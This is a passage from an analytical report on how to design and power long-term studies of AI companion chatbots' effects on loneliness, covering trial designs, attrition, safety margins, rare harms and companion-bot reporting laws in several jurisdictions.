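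| Provider-run experiment | Chance keeps users on different companion behaviours for months | Which behaviour is better during use | No group without a companion |

### Assigning or encouraging new users

Guingrich and Graziano gave Replika to people who had not sought it out. A trial that did this for two years and then surveyed everyone for another ten could answer all three questions, but only if the treatment group kept using the companion and the control group did not start. Most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants stopped using Replika soon after the payments ended, and nothing prevents people in a control group from starting. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed British adults before a month-long trial of warm and detached chatbots. A third had used AI for company or emotional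 support in the past year, mostly through general assistants, so many people in a control group could start without downloading a new app.

An encouragement design lets people choose and randomises only the offer. Suppose a phone company gives 10,000 randomly chosen customers a free year of a companion app and offers nothing to another 10,000. In the first group 45% use a companion, compared with 15% in the second, and after a year the first group is 0.03 SD less lonely on average. The offer raised use by 30 percentage points, so:

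benefit among those persuaded = 0.03 ÷ 0.30 = 0.10 SD

The Boston researchers used the same arithmetic to turn the effect of preschool offers into an effect of attending. The arithmetic requires that chance decided who got the offer, that the offer discouraged no one from using a companion, and that one customer's offer did not affect another customer's loneliness. The offer must also affect loneliness only by changing who uses a companion. If the gift itself reduced loneliness by 0.01 SD, the true benefit would be 0.02 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.07 SD.

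Dividing by 0.30 also magnifies chance error. Even with 20,000 customers, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.10 SD benefit would run from about 0.01 to 0.19. The estimate applies only to the 30% who use the app because it is free. It excludes the 15% who would have used a companion anyway, a group that probably includes the heaviest users.

A long follow-up can also make the estimated effect of use misleading. Suppose the free year ends and the gap in use shrinks to 5 percentage points while the gap in loneliness stays at 0.03 SD. Dividing the loneliness gap by the use gap would give an implausibly large effect of 0.60 SD, because benefits that other people gained in the first year would be attributed to the few extra current users. Researchers could divide by the difference in total months of use instead, but they would have to assume that every month has the same effect.

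### Two weeks without AI

In a withdrawal experiment, people who already use a product stop using it for a set time. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, by Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, describes one that ran from May to July 2026. The 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. They used a browser extension to block 36 AI services and checked ChatGPT histories for messages sent from any device.

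The one-day control group follows a design that Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues used with about 35,000 people in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). Both groups give up AI for some time, so both feel that they are in a study about abstaining. This should reduce demand effects, though people who give up AI for two weeks may still expect to notice more than those who give it up for a day.

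Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD in the 14-day group relative to the controls (p = 0.03). In-person contact rose by 0.18 SD and social support by 0.10 SD. In daily surveys, the gap between the groups in the number of social interactions widened over the two weeks. Emotional state, broader well-being and hours worked did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, the 14-day group was 0.16 SD less lonely than the controls. Its members also reported feeling more competent and more in control of life, though neither difference had been significant at the end of the withdrawal.

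The rise from 0.10 to 0.16 does not establish that the benefit grew. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 and 0.03 to 0.30, which overlap heavily. The 0.10 figure averages several surveys, while the 0.16 figure comes from one survey that only 442 people answered.

The result also cannot be read as an effect of companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. About 8% of written responses mentioned asking people for help that the participant would otherwise have sought from AI. Someone who asks her sister for a recipe also gets a conversation. People who use Replika for comfort might also see more of others if they stopped, or they might just lose the comfort.

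Controls dropped out at a higher rate than abstainers. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the control group were still answering surveys, and at the later follow-up 76% and 66% were. Money may explain the difference, since the bonus for abstaining was $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the control group. If the missing controls were 0.30 SD less lonely than those who replied, perhaps because they were out with friends, the full control group would be about 0.10 SD less lonely than it appears. The later effect would then shrink from 0.16 to 0.06 SD, assuming that the missing abstainers resembled those who replied. If the missing controls were lonelier, the true effect would be larger. Zhao and colleagues got similar results for the end of the withdrawal when they adjusted for recorded differences between people who dropped out and people who stayed, but they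 could not adjust for differences they did not record.

Participants' accounts of their AI use are also uncertain. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the controls did (a gap of 0.43 SD). The ChatGPT records that 326 people shared also showed less use in the 14-day group, but the difference was small and not significant. People may have misjudged their use, or the records may have been too few and too variable to show a real change. If the abstainers really were still using AI less, the 0.16 SD difference in loneliness was not purely an after-effect of the two weeks.

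Abstaining from ChatGPT reduced loneliness more among people who had held an account for longer, but not more among those who used it for more time each day. The first result would fit a harm that builds up slowly. But account age was not randomly assigned, and early users may differ from later ones in other ways. OpenAI funded the participants' compensation through a research grant and had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish.

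### Why removal is not introduction in reverse

Long use of ChatGPT can leave changes that two weeks without it do not reverse, so we cannot conclude from the experiment that taking up ChatGPT makes people 0.10 SD lonelier.

A withdrawal trial, which measures what happens when people stop using a companion, can make a harmful companion look helpful. For example, a man's companion might comfort him enough to lower his loneliness by 0.10 SD, but over two years of use he might also lose touch with friends, which raises it by 0.20 SD. He is then 0.10 SD lonelier than if he had never started. When he stops, he loses the comfort at once but does not regain his friends, so his loneliness rises by another 0.10 SD. In a withdrawal trial of people like him, the companion would appear to reduce loneliness. This design could also miss a benefit. A woman who used a companion to practise difficult conversations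 might keep the skill after she stops, so the trial would show no effect.

The act of giving up a chatbot can also affect users. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about conversations ending rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. A short withdrawal trial among attached users might therefore measure distress that would pass within a month. It might equally measure extra socializing in the first fortnight due to the novelty of the break.

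People who quit a platform also fill the time with something else. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, giving up Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but about three-quarters of that time went to other phone apps. People who left Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram, but these figures compare each platform with what replaced it, which was mostly other apps rather than time with friends.

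When one person stops using a product, that also doesn't change what their friends do. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked American students how much they valued TikTok. Users would pay an average of $55 to keep their own access for four weeks, but they would also pay $24 to switch it off for everyone on campus, themselves included. Many feared missing out if they left alone. A private chat with Replika probably creates less of that pressure, but a person who gives it up may still have friends who are busy with their own AI companions.

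### When the company pulls the plug

When a companion app shuts down, all its users lose access, including devoted users who would never volunteer for a withdrawal trial. Users do not choose the date, so the timing of the loss does not depend on how any one of them is doing. A researcher who had surveyed them beforehand could follow them for a year and compare them with users of a similar app that stayed open.

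Most existing studies are less complete. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study in which Jaime Banks collected written accounts from 58 users around the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Banks found that users could experience the closure as the loss of a relationship. Such accounts describe the loss well but cannot show how the same people would have fared if the app had stayed open. People who care enough to respond may also be more attached than most users.

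Grief is the larger obstacle to drawing conclusions about companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites a case study in which Replika users treated the removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as equivalent to their companion's death. If loneliness rises after such an event, the companion may have been helping, or its sudden loss may have hurt. The rise is therefore poor evidence about whether the companion was good for its users.

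How a companion is shut down also affects its users. *Disrupted Companionship* reports that a warning reduced feelings of loss compared with a sudden end, especially among more attached users. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users' experience depended partly on whom they blamed and whether they thought the change could be reversed. Two shutdowns could therefore have different effects even if the companions had been equally good for their users. Following users for years would help separate the initial grief from any lasting effect, provided they did not move to another companion.

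### Effects that spread between people

Most trials assume that one person's assignment does not affect anyone else, which is doubtful among friends. In a hypothetical example, pupils in school year groups without a companion app average 40 points on a loneliness scale. In other year groups, researchers randomly give the app to half the pupils. Those with the app average 41, and their classmates without it average 42 because friends with the app reply less in the evenings. A trial run only in the mixed year groups would show the app reducing loneliness by one point, although both halves are lonelier than pupils in year groups with no app. Such a trial could also understate a benefit if pupils with the app became better company for everyone else.

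Researchers can detect such effects by randomizing twice, first the share of each year group that gets the app and then which pupils get it. The Chicago Heights preschool experiment also randomized twice to measure the effect of classmates. Among adults, researchers could randomly assign groups of friends or student halls of residence, though few people have all their friends in one place.

A British trial of social media limits will assign pupils by whole year group. According to ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a public register of trials, the researchers hope to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford. In some year groups, an app will limit social media to an hour a day and block it overnight, while in others it will only record screen time. Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children’s mental health* says that everyone in a year group gets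 the same conditions so that the trial can capture effects among friends.

This makes the result more relevant to a school or a government, which would restrict everyone at once. But the trial compares restricting all pupils with restricting none, so it will not separate the effect of a pupil's own restriction from the effect of their friends' restrictions. Pupils also have siblings and friends in other years, which could make the two conditions look more alike. The intervention lasts six weeks, so even a clear result would not answer the long-run questions.

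### Staggered releases

When a product reaches one community before another, it also affects groups of friends together. Facebook spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005. A study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that its arrival worsened students' mental health.

Researchers could study a companion's staggered release across colleges with difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of Replika users' posts. Suppose loneliness rises by four points at colleges that get the companion this year and by one point at colleges still waiting. Researchers would attribute the extra three points to the companion, but they would be wrong if the company had launched first where demand was high and students were already becoming lonelier. Randomizing the order of release would fix this at little cost to the company.

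Colleges with the product can be compared with colleges without it only until the last college gets it. To measure a three-year effect, some colleges would have to wait three years, and their students could use ChatGPT for company in the meantime. The study would then estimate the effect of adding a dedicated companion when students already have chatbots. That could be useful to a regulator considering one product, but it would reveal little about life without any social AI.

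### Provider-run experiments and changing products

A company could study long-run effects without a long wait by randomly giving existing users different versions of their companion. One group might have a companion that often suggests calling a friend, while another keeps the usual one. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to warmer or more detached versions, provides a template. It also found changes in some beliefs after a month of sessions that it did not detect after a single session. For example, participants with warm versions became more likely to believe that AI is really conscious, by about 5 points out of 100.

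If the company ran such a trial for a year, users could talk as much as they liked, and no approaching end date would distort their answers. To learn whether either version was better than no companion, the researchers would need to add a withdrawal group or randomly delay access for some new users.

The researchers must also survey everyone they assigned, including people who left for a competitor, because the users who stay with a warm version may be lonelier than those who stay with a detached one. The company's records cannot show how the people who left are doing.

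Meta's work with Allcott and colleagues is one model for sharing control. Meta invited users and switched off their accounts, while unpaid independent academics had the final say over the planned analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Even with invitations at the top of people's news feeds, fewer than 1% of those invited completed the experiment, so having many users does not guarantee a company a representative sample.

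The product may also change before the study ends. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash. OpenAI later ended outside developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026. A trial of ChatGPT as a companion lasting all of 2025 would have tested at least two products and, for some participants, the loss of the first. If one version reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD and the next raised it by the same amount, the average for the year could suggest that ChatGPT had no effect.

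Researchers can keep the product fixed, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. This makes the cause of any effect clear, but their model was far smaller than the leading systems of the time, and by the end of a five-year trial few people would be using anything like it. Researchers can also let the company update the product and estimate the effect of access to whatever it offers. This is closer to what users experience, but the results are harder to apply to the next version. A provider could combine the two designs by keeping a random group on the old version for six months after each update, which would show whether the update had helped or harmed people.

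### Assigning companions to minors and people in crisis

Researchers should randomly assign people to different options only if they do not already know which is better and neither carries an unacceptable risk. These conditions are difficult to guarantee for someone in crisis. A trial could give everyone ordinary care and randomly assign some people to use a companion as well, but it would need staff who could step in if the chatbot responded badly. Taking a companion away may be no safer, since two weeks without Replika could be dangerous for a man who talks to no one else most nights.

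For children, a parent's consent and the child's own agreement are necessary but may not be enough, because a year with an assigned companion could affect friendships at an age the child will not have again. Randomly assigning time limits or safer settings to teenagers who already use companions is easier to defend, but restriction also carries risks. The IRL Trial has ethical approval, yet according to its registry entry, pupils may lose social support or be bullied because they are left out of events.

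Excluding vulnerable people from trials protects them only from the experiment, since they can still use the products. It also leaves the least evidence about the people who may have the most to lose or gain. Researchers could reasonably start with low-risk adults and include more vulnerable people only as evidence of safety accumulates, with independent monitors who can stop the trial.

Rules for stopping a trial early need care because early results can mislead. If loneliness falls in the first month, researchers may think it unfair to keep withholding the companion from the control group. Giving it to them would end the comparison before anyone could learn whether the benefit lasts or reverses. A rule that stops the trial quickly for serious harm, but not for a modest early benefit, would protect participants and preserve the long-run comparison.

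### Simulated users

Researchers can avoid these risks by having a language model play the user, which also lets them run a month of conversations quickly. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated users aged 3 to 29 talking with six chatbots. Each of the 432 trials covered 30 simulated days. After each day, a model updated the simulated user's psychological state, such as their separation anxiety. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the safety of the chatbot's replies from 0 to 4.

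Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate long-term risk. Their main measure is the share of trials in which the average score so far is at least as high as the score on day 1. That share fell from 100% on day 1 to between 38% and 56% by day 30, depending on the chatbot. But scores that fluctuated at random around a constant level could produce a similar fall. A trial that began with a perfect 4 would no longer count toward the share after a single 3. The researchers recommend testing for about 20 simulated days because the share hardly changed after that, but a running average changes less with each added day even if the risk keeps changing.

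The individual scores are more useful. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed well with those of three experts on a sample of 100 episodes, and the chatbots did worst at encouraging young adults' independence, averaging 1.9 out of 4. However, the ratings cover only the chatbots' replies, and no child took part, so the study provides no evidence about changes in anyone's loneliness or friendships.

Simulated experiments have another weakness, which Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may start to play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks generally, a less active man. The experiment then compares two different people as well as two coaches. Researchers can check for drift by asking the model about something the coach could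 not change, such as the man's race. Specifying more relevant details about him at the start reduces drift but may not eliminate it.

Comparisons between simulated users and real people have had mixed results. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people try four chatbots and used GPT-4o to simulate each person in the same experiment. The simulations reproduced the people's overall ranking of the chatbots, but they predicted individual judgments poorly and chose different topics. Such simulations might therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a chatbot but miss the few users whom one version harms.

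Language models can simulate participants' answers realistically and still misestimate the effects of a treatment. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared simulations with an experiment on climate messages involving 59,508 people in 62 countries. The language models matched individual answers about as well as simple statistical models did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. Their estimates were worst for what people did, as opposed to what they believed. The three language models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better. But a long-run simulation of companion use would need to predict behaviour, such as whether someone keeps calling a friend.

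Simulating years of a person's life is even harder. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that most simulations cover only a few sessions and have trouble keeping a character consistent as its circumstances change. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that simulations may also misrepresent people's identities and health conditions.

Researchers can use a simulation to find dangerous replies even if it doesn't accurately predict how people's lives will go. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from 516 psychotherapy cases and used them to find safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable people. If a company finds that its chatbot encourages a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, it can fix the fault before a real person encounters it.

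## How long to follow users, and how many

Even a well-designed study will miss an effect if it ends before the effect appears or recruits too few people to detect it. How long researchers need to follow users depends on what might be changing. A comforting chat can improve someone's mood within fifteen minutes, but losing a circle of friends usually takes longer than two weeks.

### Matching the follow-up to the process

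The schedule below is reasoning from the evidence on companions and schools, not an established standard.

| What might change | When to measure it | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a chat | Before and after sessions, and the next day, for a week or two | In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, relief seemed mostly gone by the next session |
| Novelty and learning | Every two weeks until week 12 | Brazilian students lost interest in a game after week 4 and partly regained it some time after week 6 |
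| Attachment and habits of use | Months 3, 6 and 12 | Sadness about conversations ending was still rising when the British trial stopped at four weeks |
| Friendships and social skills | Months 6, 12 and 24 | People usually make and lose friends over months, though no companion trial has measured this |
| Adolescent development | Every year into early adulthood | Tennessee's reversal and Boston's benefit both appeared years after preschool |

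The last two rows are the least certain. We can't infer from preschool research when an effect on teenagers would appear, but a study that began with 13-year-olds would have to follow them until they were about 20 to cover leaving school, first jobs and early relationships.

Short-lived effects may also need long studies. A nightly chat that comforts someone in the first month may do less for them in the second year. Researchers could check this with a week of daily surveys every six months, which would tire participants less than two years of daily surveys.

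Measuring users several times is better than measuring them once, long after they start. If a companion's early benefit slowly turns into harm, its effect will pass through zero at some point. Researchers who measured only then would miss both the benefit and the harm, and they could not distinguish this companion from one that had never had any effect.

Repeated surveys also show how people were doing before they dropped out, and whether a change followed an update to the chatbot. Averaging the surveys makes estimates more precise. If answers from any two surveys have a correlation of 0.7, a study that averages four surveys needs about a fifth fewer people than a single-survey study to reach the same precision. But the average can hide an effect that changes direction over time.

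More surveys also make a striking result more likely to appear by chance, so researchers should name the most important time point in advance. Answering the questions may itself comfort people, as De Freitas and colleagues suspected. A trial could test for this by surveying a randomly chosen part of each group only at the start and the end.

Researchers should take some measurements after people have stopped using the companion. While someone still chats every night, a survey can't distinguish comfort that depends on the chats from confidence that would last without them. A survey one week after he stops may mostly capture grief or relief, so researchers should survey him again after a month, six months and a year. Limited data from the childhood programmes that Hart and colleagues studied suggest that later measurements predict lasting effects better than one taken when a programme ends.

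Because people choose when to stop, researchers should compare everyone according to their original group, or randomly choose when each person's free access ends.

### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the true effect is a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations. For 80% power, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. A result becomes significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the other 0.84 allows for bad luck in the sample. Solving for n gives:

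people per group = 2 × 2.8² ÷ effect² ≈ 16 ÷ effect²

A trial needs about 1,600 people per group to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, and about 6,300 per group for an effect of 0.05 SD. By the same calculation, Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika, with about 78 people per group, had 80% power only for effects of about 0.45 SD or more.

Real trials need different numbers because participants drop out and don't always do what the researchers ask, and because researchers can use earlier scores to improve precision.

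| Situation | People per group for 0.10 SD | People per group for 0.05 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers the final survey | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 40% drop out | 2,600 | 10,500 |
| Everyone answers, and researchers adjust for a baseline score correlated at 0.7 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 40% drop out, with the baseline adjustment | 1,300 | 5,300 |
| The same, but the groups differ in use by only 30 percentage points | 14,800 | 59,300 |

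If 40% of participants will drop out, researchers must recruit two-thirds more people than they would need with no dropout (the original number divided by 0.6). A 40% dropout rate may be optimistic for a long study, since 63% of the Character.AI users in the year-long survey did not return.

Adjusting for how lonely participants were before the trial reduces the number needed, because much of the variation in final loneliness comes from those initial differences. If initial and final scores have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 reduces the number by 49%. The reduction will probably be smaller in trials lasting several years, because early scores usually predict distant ones less well. With a correlation of 0.4, it would be only 16%.

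Differences in use matter far more. Suppose that after a year 65% of the companion group still use a companion, and 35% of the control group have started using one. Assignment has then changed use by only 30 percentage points. If a companion makes its users 0.10 SD lonelier, the gap between the groups will be just 0.03 SD. Detecting it takes about eleven times as many participants (1 ÷ 0.30²) as a trial in which everyone follows their assignment. The same arithmetic applies to an encouragement design.

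Researchers may therefore gain more by keeping a larger difference in use between the groups than by recruiting more people. If they could raise that difference to 60 points, they would need less than three times the original number of people instead of eleven times. Otherwise they will probably need a company's help to recruit enough people, as Allcott and colleagues had from Meta.

### When people drop out because of how they feel

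Recruiting more people makes up for the precision lost to attrition, but not for the bias it can cause. The error in a group's average is:

error = share missing × (average of those who stayed − average of those who left)

Equal dropout rates don't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a companion has no effect on loneliness and 40% of each group drop out. Those who leave the control group are as lonely as those who stay, but those who leave the companion group are 0.30 SD lonelier than those who stay, perhaps because the chatbot disappointed them. The remaining companion users will look 0.12 SD less lonely than the full group (0.40 × 0.30), so the companion will appear to help. If those who left the companion group were instead less lonely, perhaps because they had made friends and lost interest in the study, the same companion would appear harmful.

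Researchers can calculate how different the missing people would have to be to erase a result. A benefit of 0.10 SD with 40% of participants missing would disappear if leavers in the companion group did 0.25 SD worse than stayers and the control group had no such gap. With only 10% missing, the gap would have to be 1 SD, which is much less plausible.

This is a strong reason to spend money on keeping in touch with participants. Researchers should pay people for answering surveys whether or not they still use the app. They could also try harder to reach a random sample of those who stop replying, and ask them two or three questions. If most of that sample answered, the researchers would have a direct estimate of how the missing people differ from those who kept replying.

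### When a null result is evidence of safety

A small trial can miss a large harm, so finding no significant effect does not show that a product is safe. The result is more informative if researchers decide in advance how much harm would matter. Medical researchers do this in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a treatment is worse than the comparison treatment by more than an agreed margin.

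In the invented trials below, the margin is a 0.10 SD increase in loneliness.

| People per group | Change in loneliness (95% interval, SD) | Usual summary | Compared with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | No significant effect | A harm well above the margin is still possible |
| 2,000 | +0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) | No significant effect | The interval excludes a harm as large as the margin |
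| 20,000 | +0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | Significant harm | The harm is probably real but below the margin |

The first two trials would usually be summarized the same way, but only the second offers much reassurance. To exclude a harm of 0.10 SD with 80% power, a trial needs about 1,600 people per group if the true effect is zero. If the product causes a harm of 0.05 SD, the trial needs about four times as many people, because the true effect is only half as far from the 0.10 SD margin.

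The choice of margin is partly a moral judgment. If 10% of people are severely lonely and scores follow a bell curve, raising everyone's loneliness score by even 0.10 SD would increase that share to nearly 12%. Regulators might accept that risk for adults if the product had other benefits, but refuse it for children. A company should not set the margin alone or after seeing the data, because it could choose a figure just beyond the end of its own confidence interval.

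Low use can also make a harmful product pass a safety test. If the share of people using the product differs by only 30 percentage points between the groups, researchers must rule out a gap of 0.03 SD between the groups to rule out a harm of 0.10 SD among the people whose use changed.

The British trial by Kirk and colleagues came close to providing this kind of evidence for one comparison, between warm and detached chatbots over a month. Its interval for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05 SD) would have met a margin of 0.10 SD.

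### Rare and severe harm

An average within the margin could still hide a disaster for a few people. Suppose 1,000 people use a companion for a year and none of them attempts suicide. The true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate a group of 1,000 would have no attempts about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

If no events occur in a trial, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of users. For a trial with 78 users, that is nearly 4 in 100. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But even with 1,000 users, the limit would be 3 in 1,000, which would mean 30,000 people for a product with ten million users.

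A trial also needs a control group to show whether a companion changes the rate. If p₁ is the rate without the companion and p₂ the rate with it, then for 80% power:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 events per 1,000 people requires about 23,500 people per group, with around 24 events in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 would require about 235,000 per group. Trials that exclude people in crisis may need more participants, since they leave out those most likely to be harmed.

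Incident reports can reveal dangerous failures much sooner than long-term studies can. If a user's mother reports that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, the company can examine the conversation and fix the fault without waiting for a statistical result. But reports can't establish how often companions cause harm. If 1 person in 1,000 would have a severe crisis each year anyway, a million users would have about 1,000 crises a year even if the companion had no effect. Reports also rarely reveal prevented crises, because few people report that a chatbot helped them avoid one.

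With participants' consent, researchers running a large trial could use health records to compare hospital admissions and deaths between companion users and a control group, including among people who had stopped answering surveys. If a companion prevented more crises than it caused, its users would have fewer admissions. Records miss people who never seek treatment, so they can't replace surveys. Even a large trial may be too small to detect a difference, so monitoring has to continue after release, when many more people use the product.

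### What companies must report

Lawmakers have begun to require some monitoring of companion chatbots, but as of late 2026, much of it has not started. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 American states with laws on these products. All 12 require companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to help, but only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in effect.

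From July 1, 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) will require operators to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report. The report must contain only the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of the company's protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

Other states have similar requirements. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) require operators to publish how many referrals they make. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank. The Hawaii State Legislature requires annual reports to the state's health department starting January 1, 2028.

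A count of referrals is a poor measure of harm. If a company's referrals double from 10,000 to 20,000 in a year while its users triple from one million to three million, referrals per user fall by a third, but the California report will not include the number of users. A rise in referrals could also mean either more distress or better detection. The report will not show whether 10,000 referrals went to 10,000 people or to 500 people who each received 20, or what happened to anyone afterwards.

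California has since passed a stronger law, known as Adam's Law, for companies that allow children to use their companions. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text the governor signed on September 10, 2026. From July 1, 2027, these companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them and keep records, for at least three years, of certain conversations that indicate serious self-harm.

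The state's Attorney General must open a public complaints channel by January 1, 2028. Independent auditors must check companies' compliance by January 1, 2029, or before release for products that come out later. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. These duties should help investigators find out what went wrong in particular cases, but the law doesn't require anyone to follow children over time or compare them with children who don't use companions.

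China's national rules, in force since July 15, 2026, cover users of all ages. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that companies must file a safety assessment when they launch a service, make a major technical change, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers responses to crises, the number and ages of users, and how long they spend on the service. It doesn't score emotional dependence separately, even though the rules forbid companies from encouraging it.

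In Europe, the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. Another firm, Loyens & Loeff, confirms in *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* that stand-alone high-risk systems have until December 2, 2027 to comply. The reporting duty would apply to an AI companion only if the companion counted as high-risk.

### Making decisions before the long-term results arrive

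Researchers should start long studies when a product is released, because they can't go back later and measure how lonely its users were before they used it. But regulators shouldn't postpone every decision until the results arrive. Millions of people already use social AI, and a company may replace its product several times during a five-year study.

Regulators could then make decisions in stages as evidence arrives. For example, they might let a company offer a companion to adults after safety tests and a 12-week trial that ruled out harm above an agreed level. If the trial found a benefit, the company could advertise it as a benefit at 12 weeks, but not as a lasting one. Regulators would use one-year results to help decide whether to relax or tighten the conditions. Claims about lasting effects would draw on two-year results, including those from people who had stopped using the companion.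 Studies of teenagers would follow a longer schedule.

The regulator should set warning thresholds for each stage in advance. If users' time with friends had fallen by 0.10 SD at month 3, for instance, the company might have to survey users more often and test a version that encourages them to see people. If the whole confidence interval at month 12 lay beyond the agreed margin, the regulator could restrict the product. A credible report that the chatbot had encouraged suicide should lead to an immediate investigation, whatever the averages show.

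A warning that only prompts an extra survey needs less evidence than a ban, because a false alarm does little harm. But frequent checks produce more false alarms. Testing the accumulating data five times at the usual 5% significance threshold raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 14%. Researchers can bring this back down to 5% by using a stricter threshold at each check, and regulators should insist on that before making decisions that are hard to reverse.

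Responding to a warning can also hurt people. When China's rules took effect, two of the country's largest AI apps shut down their customised companions with about ten days' notice. Just Security reports that some users mourned companions modelled on dead relatives, and that smaller apps kept running. A regulator worried about dependence could first stop new sign-ups or limit the features causing concern, to give existing users time to adjust.

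Regulators should be as ready to loosen restrictions as to tighten them. A companion that frustrates beginners might show no benefit at week 12 and a clear one after a year, and an early drop in time spent with friends might reverse as users gain confidence. If regulators kept restrictions in place regardless of later results, people could lose a real benefit because of an early measurement.

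## Which outcomes to measure

A safety threshold protects only against harms that someone measures. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly. An evaluator who measured only loneliness would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in contact. No single outcome can show whether a companion is good for its users, and each of the usual measures misses some effects.

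### Mood, loneliness and depression

Asking people about their mood before and after a chat measures relief, which is valuable in itself, but reveals little about the rest of their day. In the University of British Columbia trial, the chatbot Sam improved mood more than a diary did, but not loneliness. Asking participants about their mood at random times would show whether the improvement outlasts the conversation.

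The quickest way to measure loneliness is to ask "How often do you feel lonely?" *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) estimated that such single questions have a reliability above 0.70. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance error. At 0.70, a true effect of 0.10 SD would look like 0.08 SD (0.10 × √0.70), and a trial would need about 43% more people to detect it than it would with a perfect measure.

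Some people, perhaps men especially, are also reluctant to call themselves lonely. The Government Statistical Service's *Loneliness harmonised standard* (2020) therefore combines the direct question with three that avoid the word, about how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Answers to these three score 1 for "hardly ever or never", 2 for "some of the time" and 3 for "often", so totals run from 3 to 9.

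ONS's *Measuring loneliness* gives "Three-Item Loneliness Scale" as the correct name for these questions. Researchers often call them the UCLA scale, but that name also covers versions with four, six, eight and 20 questions. Guingrich and Graziano used the 20-question version and Fang and colleagues used the eight-question one, so their raw scores can't be compared directly.

The three-item scale has no accepted cut-off for loneliness. Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *Single-item versus scale*, treated scores of 4 or 5 as moderate loneliness and 6 or more as severe, so a change in one answer could move someone between categories. They compared the scale with a direct question about loneliness among 43,235 middle-aged and older Canadians. Each measure classed about a quarter of people as lonely, but the two gave different results for 19% of the sample. Researchers should use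 the same questions in every survey and compare average scores rather than the number of people classed as lonely.

Neither measure records whether people or an AI relieved the loneliness. A woman who talks to Replika every night may truthfully say that she hardly ever lacks companionship, even though her friends have stopped calling. A loneliness scale would show her relief but not the loss of her friends.

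Depression and anxiety scales cover more serious distress, but they can also miss this loss if she feels content. They also overlap with loneliness scales. The direct question in the Canadian study came from a ten-item depression scale scored from 0 to 30. Moving from the worst answer to the best on that question alone would lower someone's depression score by 3 points. An evaluator should therefore not count the improvements in loneliness and depression as separate benefits.

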